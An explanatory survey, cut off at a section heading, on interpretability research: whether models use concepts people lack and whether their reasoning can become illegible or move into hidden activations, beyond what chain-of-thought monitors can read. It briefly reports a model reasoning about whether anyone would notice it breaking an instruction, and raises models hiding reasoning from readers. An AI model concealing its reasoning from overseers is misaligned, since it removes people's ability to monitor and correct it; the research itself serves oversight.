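Activity in a model that nobody has labelled is a poor guide to which concepts people lack, so it is better to start with tasks that models can do and people can't. In some of these tasks, the model responds to a pattern that people can't see, even though the pattern stands for something familiar. In others, people can see everything the model uses but have never had the idea that connects it. Researchers have good evidence that models use patterns people can't see, and some evidence that they use new ideas that people can learn. Models might also use concepts that people could never form, but so far this is supported only by argument.

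### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image-recognition networks to predict from chest x-rays whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). The x-rays came from three datasets covering about 209,000 patients. They tested each network on unseen x-rays from its own dataset and on x-rays from the other two, then did the same with other kinds of scan.

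They scored the networks by AUC. For Black patients, for example, this is the probability that a network gives a higher "Black" score to a random Black patient than to a random patient from another group. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest x-rays from the dataset it trained on | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest x-rays from another dataset | 0.96–0.98 |
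| Chest CT scans from another dataset | 0.80–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.78–0.81 |
| Chest x-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest x-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, with no image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

The networks could still predict race from images that people could no longer recognise. One filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine detail, until the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an x-ray, but networks trained on these images predicted race well. Predictions were better than chance even from images of 4 by 4 pixels, and predictions from a ninth of an x-ray were usually almost as good as those from the whole image.

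Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain the result, mostly without success. Black patients have denser bones on average, but clipping the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Disease labels alone gave an AUC of at most 0.61. But when the team trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, the AUC fell to 0.75, so disease may matter more than the labels suggest. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could also explain part of the drop.

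The comparison with people rests mostly on radiologists' widely shared belief that they can't tell a patient's race from medical images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a chest x-ray model with radiologists more directly and found that the model encoded race significantly more than they did.

### Where the signal comes from

Later work traced part of the signal to how hospitals take and process the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that these settings affect race prediction in two popular datasets, partly because of biases in the original data. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the position from which the x-ray was taken as a major contributor. They also cite a study that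 predicted race from only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, without their positions.

The position could help even if the patients' bodies did not differ. Suppose a hospital takes x-rays from the front for 70% of the patients in one group and 40% of those in another, perhaps because more of the first group are too ill to stand. The view alone would then distinguish the groups with an AUC of 0.65. That is far below 0.98, but a network can combine many such weak clues.

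Differences in how the images were acquired probably don't explain everything. Gichoya and colleagues found that models could still predict race when trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital location, although the view can vary even then. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, however, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound, but they predicted race less well and generalised poorly to another institution. The experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from other differences between the groups.

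A network that can learn to recognise race doesn't necessarily use race when diagnosing disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and trained only a small addition to predict race from its activations. The AUC was 0.64, much lower than when the whole network learns to predict race. On a second dataset, cropping the images to a box around the lungs reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss of diagnostic performance.

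In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing race from the activations of six image models. A probe could distinguish Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. When they removed everything about race that a linear formula could capture, the AUC for ten findings, such as pneumonia, fell by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure lowered the AUC 12 times as much, even though heart failure was harder to read from the activations. But a small nonlinear network could still recover race after the removal, with an AUC of 0.91, so the models might use race in ways this test does not detect.

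People cannot see or fully explain the pattern that models use to identify race from x-rays, which matters a great deal for anyone checking a medical system for bias. But this is weak evidence that models use alien concepts, because race is a human category, and the view and brightness of an x-ray are easy to describe.

### Images that look mislabelled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that image networks can also learn from patterns that look like meaningless noise. Researchers already knew that a change to a photo far too small to mislead a person could make a network misclassify it. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that such changes altered something real in the photo, while many others regarded the misclassification as a flaw in the network.

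A feature can be defined as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, because its sign then tends to match the label. It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change allowed to each image. If the average is 0.3 and such changes can lower it by 0.5, the feature is useful but non-robust. Training a network only for accuracy favours the use of such a feature, because it helps predict the label.

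To test whether such features exist, they built a training set from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photos.
2. They took each photo, for example one of a dog, and picked a class such as "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until the network answered "cat".
3. They labelled the altered photo "cat", though to a person it still showed a dog.
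4. They trained a new network on nothing but these photos, then tested it on normal ones with correct labels.

To a person, the training set would have looked mislabelled. The new network still classified 63.3% of the normal test photos correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a harder version, the new label was always the next class on a list, so every dog became a "frog". A network that learned from the visible dogs would call every dog in the test a frog. The new network got 43.7% right, which means the invisible patterns often outweighed the visible ones.

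Eric Wallace proposed a more ordinary explanation in a reply published the same year. He showed that networks can also learn from another network's mistakes on unaltered photos. On this view, the wrong labels pass information from the first network to the second, much as lists of numbers pass on a preference for owls in subliminal learning. The two explanations are compatible, because the first network must have learned its patterns from its training data, and those patterns do help it classify new photos.

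Non-robust features come closer than race does to being something people lack, because nobody has a name for the individual patterns. But they still predict familiar categories such as "dog", and a person could in principle detect one with a calculator. To look for new concepts, researchers need a model that has learned something experts don't know.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using human games. It became stronger than any person, so it presumably uses ideas that the best players don't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to people.

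They started with positions where a later version of AlphaZero disagreed with an earlier one about the best move. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separates the preferred line from the rejected ones. If *z* is the list of activations for a position, they wanted

*v*·*z*(preferred line) > *v*·*z*(rejected line)

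at matching points along the two lines. Many directions could satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This favours directions that depend on few activations. Each direction was a candidate for an idea that guides AlphaZero's planning.

They then applied two filters. To test for novelty, they recorded AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on games between people, and summarised each set as a few basic directions. They kept a candidate if they could rebuild it more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the human ones. To test for teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not choose the right moves and trained it on positions where the candidate was especially strong. They kept the candidate if this student then chose the right moves in new positions.

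Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts that passed. They first solved positions without help, as a baseline. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those positions, with no explanation in words. Finally they solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often than they had in the baseline.

This is the best evidence that people can learn a concept from a model's internals, but the study was very small, and the gains varied widely between players. Each player solved only a few dozen positions, so a move or two could account for the smaller gains. No comparison group practised on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so it is hard to tell whether players learned a concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style. A grandmaster might also pick the right move for a different reason from AlphaZero's.

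Most candidate concepts failed the filters, and Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters only concepts that another network had already learned from examples. The rejected candidates may have been noise, or concepts too hard to teach this way. The experiment therefore shows that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but it can't show how many they are unable to learn.

### New words for machine concepts

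The grandmasters learned from examples but had no name for what they had learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin names for such concepts. They say machines and people divide the world into different concepts, so describing a model only in existing words will often be misleading. A good new word would be precise but general enough to reuse.

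Hewitt and colleagues make a new word by adding a token to a model's vocabulary. They then train only the list of numbers that represents the token, using examples of the behaviour that the word should stand for. After that, anyone using the model can put the word in an ordinary prompt. They made one word that controlled the length of answers and another that made answers more varied.

In both tests, a model learned a word for something people already understand. Teaching people a word for a model's concept is harder, because a person can't learn a word by having a few numbers adjusted. In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words. They tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed although they made little sense to people. They used ordinary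 words that seem unrelated to the behaviour but have a similar effect on the model.

Such "machine-only synonyms" are a reason for caution about methods that explain activations in sentences, because a plain English explanation can affect a model in the same way as the original word without telling a person what the word means.

### Xeno-representations

*Xeno-Interpretability*, which Pierucci and colleagues published in September 2026, goes further. It proposes that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, and calls these xeno-representations. The definition uses three sets. *M* contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. *H* contains those that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. The rest are the xeno-representations:

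*X* = *M* \ *H*, meaning everything in *M* that is not in *H*.

A pattern in the activations belongs to *M* only if it tracks some regularity across different inputs and plays a reproducible part in what the model computes. This rules out the endless arbitrary ways of grouping activations that someone could define mathematically.

The proposal depends on separating identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce its activity and change it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it distinguishes. Biologists have similarly found structure in the rhythm and tempo of sperm whales' calls but still don't know what much of it is for. Pierucci and colleagues give three criteria for a candidate.

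1. Researchers can find the same internal structure again across a defined set of contexts.
2. Intervening on it changes the model's later computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods for describing its meaning give a weak or unstable answer, even though the structure itself is stable.

The second criterion is a causal test. If *Z* is the candidate's value and *Y* is some measurable result, the test asks whether

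*P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + δ)) ≠ *P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*)).

Here "do" means that researchers set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. They also need random changes as a control and fresh data for the test. If they tested 1,000 useless candidates with a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 50 would pass by chance.

Nobody has found a xeno-representation. Pierucci and colleagues report no candidate, and all their examples are hypothetical. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might call this "a broken expectation", but that might only be the nearest phrase for a more exact distinction that the model uses.

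A stranger example is the midpoint between a model's activations for "love" and those for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the existence of this midpoint is trivial by itself, since any two lists of numbers have one. It would be interesting only if the model had a stable state there that affected what it did next.

### Could the criteria find one?

The first two criteria are strict but ordinary, and good interpretability work already meets them. The third is much weaker because it depends on the methods available at the time. Networks that multiply modulo a prime could have met all three criteria before researchers applied the right Fourier transform to them. The structure was stable, the networks depended on it, and the standard description was poor, even though mathematicians had understood the missing idea for centuries.

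Franco and colleagues' study of Gemma-2 2B left 69% of the attention signals without an adequate description, which suggests that a search for concepts people lack could turn up many false candidates. A serious search would have to start with signals like these and rule out the mundane explanations, such as noise or a poorly worded label, one at a time.

The definition also doesn't specify whether "no adequate human concept exists" means that nobody has the concept yet or that nobody could ever have it. Pierucci and colleagues present their claim as stronger than the claim that models have ideas people can understand once shown them, such as AlphaZero's. But they also hope that researchers will eventually translate some xeno-representations, which would be impossible if people could never form the concepts. Their criteria can at best support the claim that nobody has the concept yet, because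 however many descriptions fail, the next one might succeed. Their separate argument from the number of possible descriptions concerns what models could contain, not what they do contain.

### Do researchers find only what they look for?

If models can represent so many different things, it is puzzling that researchers keep finding familiar ones, such as truth, refusal and sentiment. Pierucci and colleagues compare this puzzle to the Fermi paradox, the question of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. They answer that most methods look only for human concepts.

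Many methods can find only concepts that people already have. A probe for truth is trained on statements that people have labelled true or false, so it can't discover a category that nobody has labelled. The same applies to steering directions that researchers build by comparing two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones. The Jacobian lens returns only words in the model's vocabulary, so J-space is verbal by construction. We should therefore expect these methods to return familiar concepts whether or not models also contain unfamiliar ones.

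Evidence from methods that start from the model is harder to dismiss. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, and neurons exist before anyone studies them. Yet Cammarata judged that only 2–4% of neuron poles were not yet understood, which would be surprising if models used many concepts that people lack.

Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers still judge these methods by whether the results get sensible labels. They have a point here too, because a label can be too coarse. Someone who labelled the feature in their example "broken expectation" could pass an easy test, such as telling texts that activate it from random ones, and still miss the finer distinction. Language models trained on human text also produce most automated labels, and they tend to use familiar descriptions.

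In the stricter test by Tigges and colleagues, values simulated from the labels repaired 73% of the repairable damage at high activations, so descriptions in ordinary words captured most of what the neurons contributed there. The other 27% could be due to clumsy wording, imperfect simulation or something people have no word for, and we can't tell which from the score.

The argument from biased methods explains why failing to find xeno-representations is only weak evidence against them, but it is not evidence that they exist. The argument also becomes less convincing as label-free methods explain more of what models do.

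### Human text as a reason to expect human concepts

Language models learn to predict what people write, and people write with human concepts. A model that tracks whether a sentence is about Paris or anger will predict the next word better than one that doesn't. Later training also favours human concepts, because it rewards answers that people like. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this should create a large overlap between *M* and *H*.

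Human and model concepts need not overlap completely. People follow many regularities in their writing without being aware of them, and a model could benefit from combining sentence structure, punctuation and rare words into a single quantity that no linguist has named. Still, text is probably the least promising place to look for concepts that people lack. Pierucci and colleagues mention systems that learn from electronic noses, which record how an array of gas sensors responds over time, and from touch sensors that photograph how a soft surface deforms. People have few words for smell and touch, and these devices don't make the same distinctions as our senses.

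Models that learn from one another may also drift away from human categories. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents started with human language and were then trained only to succeed at a shared task. Their messages remained useful to them but drifted from ordinary language unless the training included something to prevent it. An unfamiliar code can still express familiar ideas, so these experiments give a reason to look for non-human concepts in such models but don't show that the models have them.

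### Do capable models converge?

Comparisons between models give another reason to expect them to use familiar concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They claimed that this happens even between models trained on images and models trained on text. If all good learners come to represent the world in roughly the same way, perhaps people and models do too.

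One test runs pictures through a vision model and their captions through a language model. For each picture, researchers find the ten other pictures whose activations are closest to its own. They do the same for its caption and count how many of the ten neighbours match. If three match, the pair scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all pairs. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance. Other tests compare the whole arrangement of activations instead of just the neighbours.

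In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that bigger models can score higher on some of these tests without being more alike.

- A wider model has more numbers in each layer. When that number is large compared with the number of examples, whole-arrangement scores rise even for unrelated random data.
- A deeper model has more layers to compare. Researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a lucky match.

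To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This showed how high the score could go by chance. They set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed at most about 5% of the time and rescaled the real score *s* to

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

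A score of 0.6 looks impressive, but if τ is 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, linear CKA, a standard score for comparing whole arrangements, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for the neighbour test barely changed, staying near 0.85. Video and language models showed the same pattern if the video model was large enough.

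Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which says that models converge on which things they represent as close to each other, but not on how far apart they place everything. Similarly, two people might agree on which villages are next to each other and still draw very different maps. The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one but compatible with it.

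Even agreement about neighbours may be coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a study in which the neighbour score for vision and language models fell sharply on larger sets of examples when the number of neighbours stayed fixed, but was stable when that number grew in proportion to the set. The ten nearest pictures are about the closest 1% of a set of 1,024 but the closest 0.01% of a set of 100,000, so matching them in the larger set requires much finer agreement. The models seem to be more alike in placing dogs near other dogs than in which dogs they place closest together.

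### Why agreement between models is not legibility

Even if future work established strong convergence, people might still be unable to understand what the models had converged on. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could independently arrive at the same distinction while people had no description for it.

Different networks can learn the same patterns, even when people can't see them. Gichoya and colleagues trained three network designs to recognise race from x-rays, and all of them succeeded. Small changes that make one image network misclassify a photo often make a separately trained network misclassify it too. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to both networks having learned the same non-robust features. In these cases, agreement between networks shows that there is a real pattern in the data but doesn't make it visible to people.

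Besides representing the same world, the models in these comparisons mostly learn from photos that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to the training data. Human data could make what the models have in common more human, but that similarity might disappear in models trained on something else.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern in a model is active for every horse and also for some cows on dark nights. It might represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Scores based on how activations vary together can't distinguish these readings, because both fit the same activations. Even if two models matched perfectly on such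 a score, we would still not know what either one represents.

Measures of overall similarity can also miss small but important parts of a model's activity. J-space, for example, is a small part of Claude's activity, but changing it can change Claude's answer. An unfamiliar feature of similar size could have a large effect on behaviour while barely changing which pictures or captions count as neighbours.

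Differences between models would not prove that their concepts are beyond human understanding. The Clock and Pizza networks add numbers in different ways, and people can follow both. To find out whether people can learn a model's concept, researchers have to try teaching it to them, which they have so far done in chess with four players.

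## Can models reason in steps that people cannot read?

Even if people had words for every concept in a model, they might not be able to follow what it does with them, because the order of the steps in a long calculation also matters. Today's chatbots write many of their steps in a chain of thought, which developers can read. Reading it stops being useful if the text becomes illegible, or if the model no longer needs to write because it can do the same work in its activations. The second case is called latent reasoning, or "neuralese" by some researchers.

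### The Facebook bots

Facebook researchers trained small neural networks to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practised against each other for a reward that depended on the deal they got. The reward did not favour good English, so when both bots kept learning at once, their messages degenerated into strings such as "to me to me to me". In 2017, newspapers around the world exaggerated the story, reporting that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a secret language.

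The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let only one bot in each pair learn, which kept the English readable. They did not abandon the project in alarm, and nobody showed that the repetition was a code.

The drift was real, and the same pressure exists today. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Earlier training relied almost entirely on text that people had written or judged, which kept models close to ordinary language. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training that rewards only the outcome might no longer favour legible text, especially if developers do much more of it.

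### "Disclaim", "vantage" and "marinade"

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, often used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" where they made no sense. The evaluation group METR found "marinade" many times in the reasoning of a later model, GPT-5, and couldn't work out what it meant. In one coding task, GPT-5 wrote "Now we also must ensure marinade", followed by the name of a model it had to call.

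Readers can often get the gist anyway. OpenAI published some reasoning from an experimental model that had been told not to use code for its calculations. The reasoning covered whether anyone would notice if the model did so, included the oddly worded but understandable sentence "They can inspect vantage of conversation", and ended with a decision to obey.

It is hard to tell whether newer models write more clearly, because OpenAI publishes few of their chains of thought. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look much like o3's, perhaps because all three share a base model. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share in GPT-5. Words in these scripts may still be legible to someone who knows the language.

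Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used a language model to grade the readability of 14 reasoning models' chains of thought. Most of the models, but not the Claude models, produced some passages that neither people nor AI monitors could easily follow, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. Harder questions led to less legible reasoning.

Jose also tested whether the strange passages helped. When a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%. But when models tried the same question many times, the less legible attempts were no more likely to be right. The drop in accuracy suggests that the deleted passages contained something useful, though this could have been the numbers and half-sentences scattered among the odd words. Removing parts of an argument could also confuse a model, whatever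 those parts said.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) tries to sort cases of strange wording in models' reasoning into types. There are rival explanations for the strange words: they could be shorthand that has acquired a useful meaning, a deliberate way of hiding something, or text that serves no purpose. Training could produce useless text because a reward for a correct answer reinforces every token that led up to it, including any that did nothing.

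One informal experiment supports the last explanation. A user added several of the odd words to a request for a new kind of sudoku, and o3 ignored them. When the user added random words instead, its output mentioned the nonsense, and the words affected its answer. This suggests that o3 treats its own odd words as filler, at least in a prompt. Different words may well have different explanations, and nobody has shown that any of them form a hidden language.

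### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Garbled text matters more if models need to write in order to reason, and Korbak and colleagues argue that an ordinary transformer does need to for hard enough problems. During a forward pass, information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one, even through attention. It returns from the top of the network to the bottom only through the tokens the model writes.

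Suppose a model has four layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. After four steps, the model has no layers left. To do a fifth, it has to write some text and start again from the first layer with that text as input. A longer prompt wouldn't help, because it lets the model do more in parallel but doesn't add layers.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that by default people can understand it. The first conclusion follows from how a transformer is built. People can understand the chain of thought because models learn from human text and tend to keep using words the way people do, but a model could in principle use the same words with completely different meanings.

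The argument also shows only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text. A model could write out the harmless part and do the rest in its activations. And the argument doesn't establish how hard a problem has to be before the model needs to write out steps, which depends on how much reasoning the model can do in a single pass.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how many steps in a row a model can compute without writing them down. They break a network's calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or turning a negative number into zero. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so they count only the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds,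 for example, because adding in pairs leaves four sums, then two, then one. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up.

Their smallest worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Longest chain of operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), turn negatives into zero (1) | 2 |
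| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), turn negatives into zero (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Someone could write the same calculation less efficiently and get a bigger number, so the definition uses the shallowest version:

depth(*f*) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute *f*, of the longest path through the circuit

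A circuit here is a diagram of simple operations. Its size must stay within a limit that depends on the number of weights. Without that limit, almost any calculation would look shallow, because a circuit could be a huge table listing the right output for every possible input.

The last step is to mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens a model writes. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impossible in practice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on the depth.

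For Google's Gemma 3 family, the bounds are 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text matters even less. For the largest model, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens),

so going from a short prompt to the maximum of about 131,000 tokens adds only a few hundred. A chain of thought can contain far more computation than this in total, but a readable token appears after every pass.

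Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules and give a rough formula for ordinary transformers. With *L* layers, *d* activations per layer for each token, and *S* tokens of text, the depth is about

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens of text has a depth of 8,600. Doubling the width raises the depth only to 9,000, but doubling the number of layers raises it to 17,200. None of the open models that Sheffield and colleagues examined exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over recent years. Developers have gained most of their extra sequential computation from longer chains of thought instead.

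The measure has some problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program for calculating the bounds automatically gives results about 28% higher than their hand calculations. It also gave a low depth for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token, and they took this as a sign that such models are usually shallower. But in Gemma 4, the same program gives a higher depth for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (21,235) than for the 31-billion-parameter model (13,750).

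More importantly, the number depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count any text as readable if it comes from a model that first learned to produce human language, even if later training has garbled it. They chose this rule so that developers can work out the depth before training a model. A chain of thought full of "marinade" therefore doesn't raise a model's opaque serial depth. The measure describes how much hidden sequential work a design allows, and someone still has to check whether the text between stretches of hidden work makes sense.

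### Recurrent networks and continuous latent reasoning

Other designs allow much longer hidden paths. A recurrent network passes a hidden state directly from each token to the next, so information can travel through the whole text without being written out. In continuous latent reasoning, which Meta's Coconut method uses, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of writing a token.

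Suppose a model has 50 layers and takes 10,000 reasoning steps. We can compare roughly by counting one pass through a layer, or one move to the next token in a recurrent network, as one unit.

| Design | What carries results forward | Longest hidden path |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens | 50 |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state passed along each layer | About 10,050 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The final activations, used as the next input | 500,000 |

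The recurrent path is 10,050 steps long, the sum of 50 layers and 10,000 tokens, because information can move up one layer or along one token at a time. With continuous latent reasoning, information goes through all 50 layers for every token, so the path grows to 500,000 steps. A memory that stores activations between conversations would be worse still. If the model can read a memory, work on it and write it back, the number of layers and tokens alone does not limit the length of the path.

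Large open models already contain some recurrence. Sheffield and colleagues found that recurrent components called Gated DeltaNets give Kimi-K3 an unusually high depth for its number of layers, which they consider somewhat concerning.

People can sometimes understand a model's hidden steps. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studied small latent-reasoning models on problems that require following a chain of links. The researchers used pairs of problems that differed at a known point in the chain, and intervened on the hidden states. In one design, changes near the start of the chain affected the answer at early steps, while changes further along affected it only at later steps. This suggests that the model searched forward one link at a time, which is easy to understand. The pattern was less clear in another latent-reasoning model, which lacked the first design's bottleneck.

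*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes a way to check for known steps in arithmetic problems. It translates each hidden state into its most likely words or numbers, then works backwards from the answer, looking for the numbers each step would have needed. This can confirm that the model used a method researchers already have in mind, but it is less useful if the model solves the problem in a way nobody expected.

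### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how much can depend on the definition of "readable". It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token at a time. After each revision, it passes on the current draft, which people can read, and a list of numbers for each position, which they can't read directly. Each list blends the representations of all the tokens that might go in that position, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The draft might therefore say "cat" where the numbers still give some weight to "dog".

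Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the opaque serial depth both ways. The bound is 608,016 if the lists are unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, and 23,571, or 1.1 times, if they are readable. The higher figure is for all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, so the typical figure is about a third as large.

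To decide between them, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the lists, keeping only the tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 3% at each position. The model's scores in mathematics, coding and science did not fall. Most of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one. The lists therefore seem to contain mostly guesses about the finished text, and the lower figure is closer to the truth for this model.

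Sheffield and colleagues would probably have to conclude the opposite. DiffusionGemma's lists are blends of several tokens, which they don't count as readable because ordinary text never contains such blends. A developer can apply their rule before training, while the test by Engels and colleagues needs a finished model. However, the rule can give a high depth to a model whose hidden states turn out to be easy to read.

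Readable drafts also don't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning. DiffusionGemma can change any token in any revision, so later words in an answer can influence earlier ones. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on details of this model's design and training, and that heavy training on outcomes might make similar models more opaque.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This adds depth without adding weights. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn, and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025).

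1. Two layers turn the input *x* into activations *e*.
2. The model starts with a random state *s*₀. A core of four layers then updates it again and again: *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁). Each loop receives the original input *e* as well as the latest state.
3. After the last loop, two more layers turn the state into probabilities for the next token.

The model has eight different layers and repeats four of them in a loop. With *r* loops, it applies 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, so it is 132 layers deep with 32 loops and 260 with 64. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32, so that the model would work with different amounts of computation.

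In an earlier training run, the model learned not to use the state from the previous loop, and 32 loops worked no better than one. In the successful run, extra loops helped a lot on some tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, with examples of written working in the prompt, Huginn scored 0% with one loop and about 35% with 32. On a test of everyday common sense, it was already near its best after about eight loops. A version made by averaging the weights from many points in training ran well with 64 loops, twice the average number used in training.

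At the same early stage of training, Huginn did about five times as well on the mathematics problems as a version without loops. This comparison overstates the benefit of looping, because the looped model had used far more computation, although both had seen the same amount of text. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that when Huginn couldn't write out its working, more loops improved its mathematics only slightly and left it far behind models that could.

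Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, applies the idea to two models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They have 24 and 48 layers, according to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), and run them up to four times, so the larger model can apply 192 layers per token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, report that these models match ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most tests. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at combining facts.

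Ouro also learns when to stop. After each loop, a small component called an exit gate gives a probability λ of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by loop *n* is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ).

If the first three probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the totals are 0.1, 0.55 and 0.91. With a threshold of 0.8, the model stops after the third loop. Easy tokens can therefore get less hidden computation than hard ones.

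Developers can usually get more from the same computation by adding parameters than by adding loops. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that its Loopie models overcome this, because they substantially outperform ordinary transformers trained with equal computation. But the Loopie models loop only twice. The larger one has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion at a time. Ouro's developers also reduced the number of loops, from eight to four, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026).

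Researchers are still trying to use more loops. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) tests small mixture-of-experts models with up to six loops and presents methods to keep training from breaking down. For now, the designs that make the best use of computation multiply depth by two or four, much less than continuous latent reasoning could.

### Reading the state after each loop
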